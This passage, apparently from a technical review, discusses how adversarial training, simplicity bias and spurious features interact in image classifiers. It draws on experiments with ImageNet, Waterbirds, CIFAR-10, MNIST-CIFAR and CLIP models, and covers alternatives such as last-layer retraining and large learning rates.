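Suppose a model puts a weight of 1 on a core feature, and a spurious feature is almost a copy of it. Moving half the reliance to the spurious feature hardly changes the predictions but can reduce the penalty. If the spurious feature is three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect.

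| Attack | Core feature only | Both features, same scale | Both features, spurious one three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Researchers expected adversarial training to add features because spreading reliance over several features makes an attack less effective. But this benefit doesn't depend on whether the added features are harder, or even valid. In numerical examples by Moayeri and colleagues, the share of squared weight on spurious features rose with the $\ell_2$ attack budget. With an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it rose only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

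They then tested 20 robust ImageNet networks, ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s with five budgets in each norm. One test used ImageNet-9, which places objects from nine broad classes on new backgrounds. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from an image of a random class instead of another image of the same class. Accuracy fell more than it did for the standard network in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. For the ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

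On Waterbirds, each network was frozen and a new last layer was trained on the usual biased training set. Accuracy fell when a bird appeared on the wrong background, and it fell more than the standard network's did for all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks.

Lower overall accuracy could explain some of these differences, so Moayeri and colleagues also compared two kinds of difficult image. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur but preserves the link between object and background. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual settings and positions. Robust and standard networks had about the same ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but robust networks had a lower ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ordinary ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that robust networks have particular trouble with unusual scenes, although ObjectNet changes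 the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as the background.

A more direct test compared the effects of adding noise to the object and to the rest of the image. For networks trained with larger $\ell_2$ budgets, noise on the object mattered less relative to noise elsewhere. The $\ell_\infty$ networks showed the same trend on a ten-class dataset but not on one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

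The results for $\ell_2$ training are fairly consistent, but they don't show that robust networks learn more about backgrounds, since a network may rely more on the background because it has lost features of the object. In the transfer experiments of Salman and colleagues, large $\ell_2$ budgets greatly reduced accuracy on bird species, and a network that has lost much of the detail it needs to recognise a bird will tend to use the water or trees behind it. Refitting the last layer on balanced Waterbirds images, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for standard networks, would show how much bird information each robust network still has.

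An easy spurious feature can also help a network resist attacks. Moayeri and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 images with a slight red tint on most images of five classes and a slight green tint on most images of the other five. When the tint predicted the class more reliably, the networks were more accurate under attack on test images with the same tints. Higher robust accuracy can therefore come from an extra colour cue as well as from better recognition of the object.

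### When perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature

The effect isn't always harmful. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies linear classifiers on data with one core and one spurious feature. Apart from random noise, the core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples. A feature is more separable if the gap between its two clusters is larger relative to the noise.

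Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so one group of researchers replaced it with a two-stage process. They trained a classifier on ordinary data, perturbed the data to attack that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on a balanced test set, where the spurious feature doesn't help.

The $\ell_2$ perturbations did not consistently improve balanced accuracy. The $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved it over a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was severe, they helped only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one.

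A simpler calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the clusters lie at $\pm\mu_1$ for the core feature and $\pm\mu_2$ for the spurious one. The product of feature and label averages $\mu_1$ for the core feature and $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ for the spurious one. In a least-squares classifier, each feature's weight is proportional to this average divided by the variance of the product.

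An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation subtracts $\epsilon$ from both averages and leaves the variances unchanged. If $\epsilon$ is small, the feature with the smaller average loses a larger fraction of its weight. Reliance on the spurious feature therefore falls when

$$(2\zeta-1)\,\mu_2 < \mu_1.$$

The next table uses $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the core feature's average always falls by 10%, from 1 to 0.9.

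| Spurious feature agrees with label | $\mu_2$ | Spurious average, before and after | Loss | Relative reliance on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 0.50, 0.40 | 20% | Falls |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.45, 0.35 | 22% | Falls |
| 95% | 2 | 1.80, 1.70 | 6% | Rises |

An $\ell_2$ attack instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The spurious feature varies more because it is wrong in some examples, so its weight is small relative to its average. The attack therefore removes a smaller fraction of the spurious feature's average than of the core feature's. As a result, reliance on the spurious feature rises relative to the core feature, however strong the spurious feature is.

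The last row of the table most closely resembles simplicity bias, because the spurious feature is easier to separate and nearly always predicts the correct label. Here, training against an $\ell_\infty$ attack makes the network rely more on the easy feature. As in ordinary training, reliance on the harder feature increases mainly when many examples contradict the easy one.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data. Each feature in their model needs only one threshold, so one can be noisier than the other but not more complex, as a 7-slab would be. The analysis is better evidence about how adversarial training changes a classifier's reliance on two available features than about whether it makes a deep network learn a new one.

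### Complexity and robustness in CLIP models

Mądry and colleagues argued that resisting attacks can require a more complicated decision boundary, which suggests that robust networks should be less simple. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) changed the simplicity of CLIP models without adversarial training and measured how well the models resisted attacks.

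In the ResNet versions, the researchers replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother function. In the vision transformer, they changed the scale of the normalisation layers. They measured simplicity by dividing a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image by its sensitivity to fine detail. Smoother activations and smaller scales usually raised this ratio. They then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10.

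The table gives accuracy in percent. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer test sets with the same classes as CIFAR-10. The attack is projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03.

| Model | Setting | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Original | 90.2 | 86.0 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Simpler | 92.3 | 87.2 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-101 | Original | 91.6 | 86.9 | 33.9 |
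| ResNet-101 | Simpler | 92.3 | 88.7 | 22.7 |
| Vision transformer | More complex | 93.9 | 89.3 | 22.6 |
| Vision transformer | Simpler | 94.7 | 89.3 | 17.3 |

Simpler models generally did better on the new test sets and worse under attack, but there were exceptions. Smoothing the ResNet-101 slightly made it more robust to projected gradient descent. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the transformer scored best on average when Chang and colleagues made it slightly more complex. Robustness to an attack that rearranges pixels instead of following the gradient showed no steady trend.

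The attack may account for part of the difference. A smoother network's gradients guide an attack better, so the attack may come closer to finding the worst perturbation. With a stronger attack at the same budget, the gap between the original and the simpler ResNet-50 shrank from about 15 points to 10.

These results also can't show that adversarial training makes a network more complex, because the study included no adversarially trained networks. By the researchers' measure, a more complex network is more sensitive to fine detail, but adversarially trained ImageNet networks tend to be less sensitive to it. The two ways of making a network robust therefore seem to change its features in opposite ways.

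### Other ways to use harder features

Several alternatives start from features that a network already has. Netrapalli's slides describe a small convolutional network trained on coloured digits, with 32 entries in its last representation. Of these, 26 tracked colour and 4 tracked shape. If all 30 entries were equally large and equally predictive, the linear classifier with the smallest weights would take 26/30, or 87%, of its score from colour, merely because the network represented colour in more entries.

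*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) counters this by retraining the last layer with an extra penalty. A second function, $T$, tries to reconstruct the whole representation $h$ from the class scores $W^{\top}h$, and the penalty is the reconstruction error:

$$\big\|h - T(W^{\top}h)\big\|.$$

If the scores depended only on colour, $T$ could not recover the entries of $h$ that track shape. The penalty therefore pushes the last layer to use both colour and shape. On coloured digits, the penalty raised accuracy by 5% when the link between colour and digit changed. The method can't add a feature that $h$ lacks, and Netrapalli notes that it needs a fairly diverse representation to start with.

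Adversarial training can also be applied to the last layer alone, which avoids changing the earlier layers, where full adversarial training can remove useful detail. The method in the slides freezes all but the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, trains that layer on perturbed images, and then trains a smaller network to imitate the result (distillation). On DomainBed, a collection of tests on unfamiliar kinds of image, ordinary training scored 63.3%, adversarial fine-tuning with distillation 66.9%, and feature reconstruction 67.9%. Combining the last two gave 68.4%. The adversarial version by itself scored only 0.1 percentage points higher than the best earlier method, which reached 66.8%.

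Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, perturbed the representation instead of the image. They adapted a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet without labels, to a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. The digit matched the photograph's class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They tested the model on photographs from another dataset paired with random digits, so only the photograph was useful for predicting the correct class.

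| Training method | Digit agrees 95% of the time | Digit agrees 100% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 18.2 | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2 | 27.0 |
| Linear probe | 79.1 | 77.0 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| Probe with perturbations that change predictions, then fine-tuning | 86.1 | 76.1 |
| Probe with perturbations that raise uncertainty, then fine-tuning | 86.0 | 78.3 |
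| Average of several sparse probes, then fine-tuning | 86.7 | 82.4 |

Pretraining made by far the largest difference, because the network learned features of photographs before it could rely on the digit instead. Fine-tuning all the weights at once then made the network rely heavily on the digit. Fitting a probe first prevented most of this reliance, because the network could then reach a low loss without changing its earlier layers much.

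Perturbing the representation while fitting the probe added 0.6 to 2.8 points in these two settings. Averaging several sparse probes, which involves no attack, worked better. On three more realistic tasks, the benefits of these changes were smaller and less consistent. On CIFAR-10, the best version raised average accuracy on two related test sets from 86.8% to 89.0%. On a subset of ImageNet, the changes made little difference.

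Raising the learning rate is a much simpler change. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks from random weights on coloured digits, pairs of digits and a ten-class MNIST-CIFAR dataset. Higher learning rates improved accuracy on test images where the simple feature no longer predicted the label, unless they were high enough to make training unstable. The networks also relied more on the harder feature.

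They attribute this to the examples that contradict the simple feature. A high learning rate makes the network's scores grow quickly, so the network soon becomes very confident in its wrong answers on these examples. Suppose a two-class network relies on the digit, and the digit contradicts the label in 10% of the training images. If the score for the digit's class exceeds the other score by 1, those images account for 32% of the total loss. If the difference is 5, they account for 99% of the loss and almost all of the gradient.

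In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the largest share of the loss that came from these images at any point in training. Networks trained with higher learning rates were also more accurate and relied less on backgrounds on ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to constructed data.

A high learning rate doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a better rule from the examples that a simple feature gets wrong. Shah and colleagues' networks memorised most of the exceptions to the noisy linear feature, although the search for the best settings included learning rates from 0.001 to 0.3. In their version of MNIST-CIFAR, the digit always predicts the label, so there are no exceptions whose influence a higher learning rate could increase.
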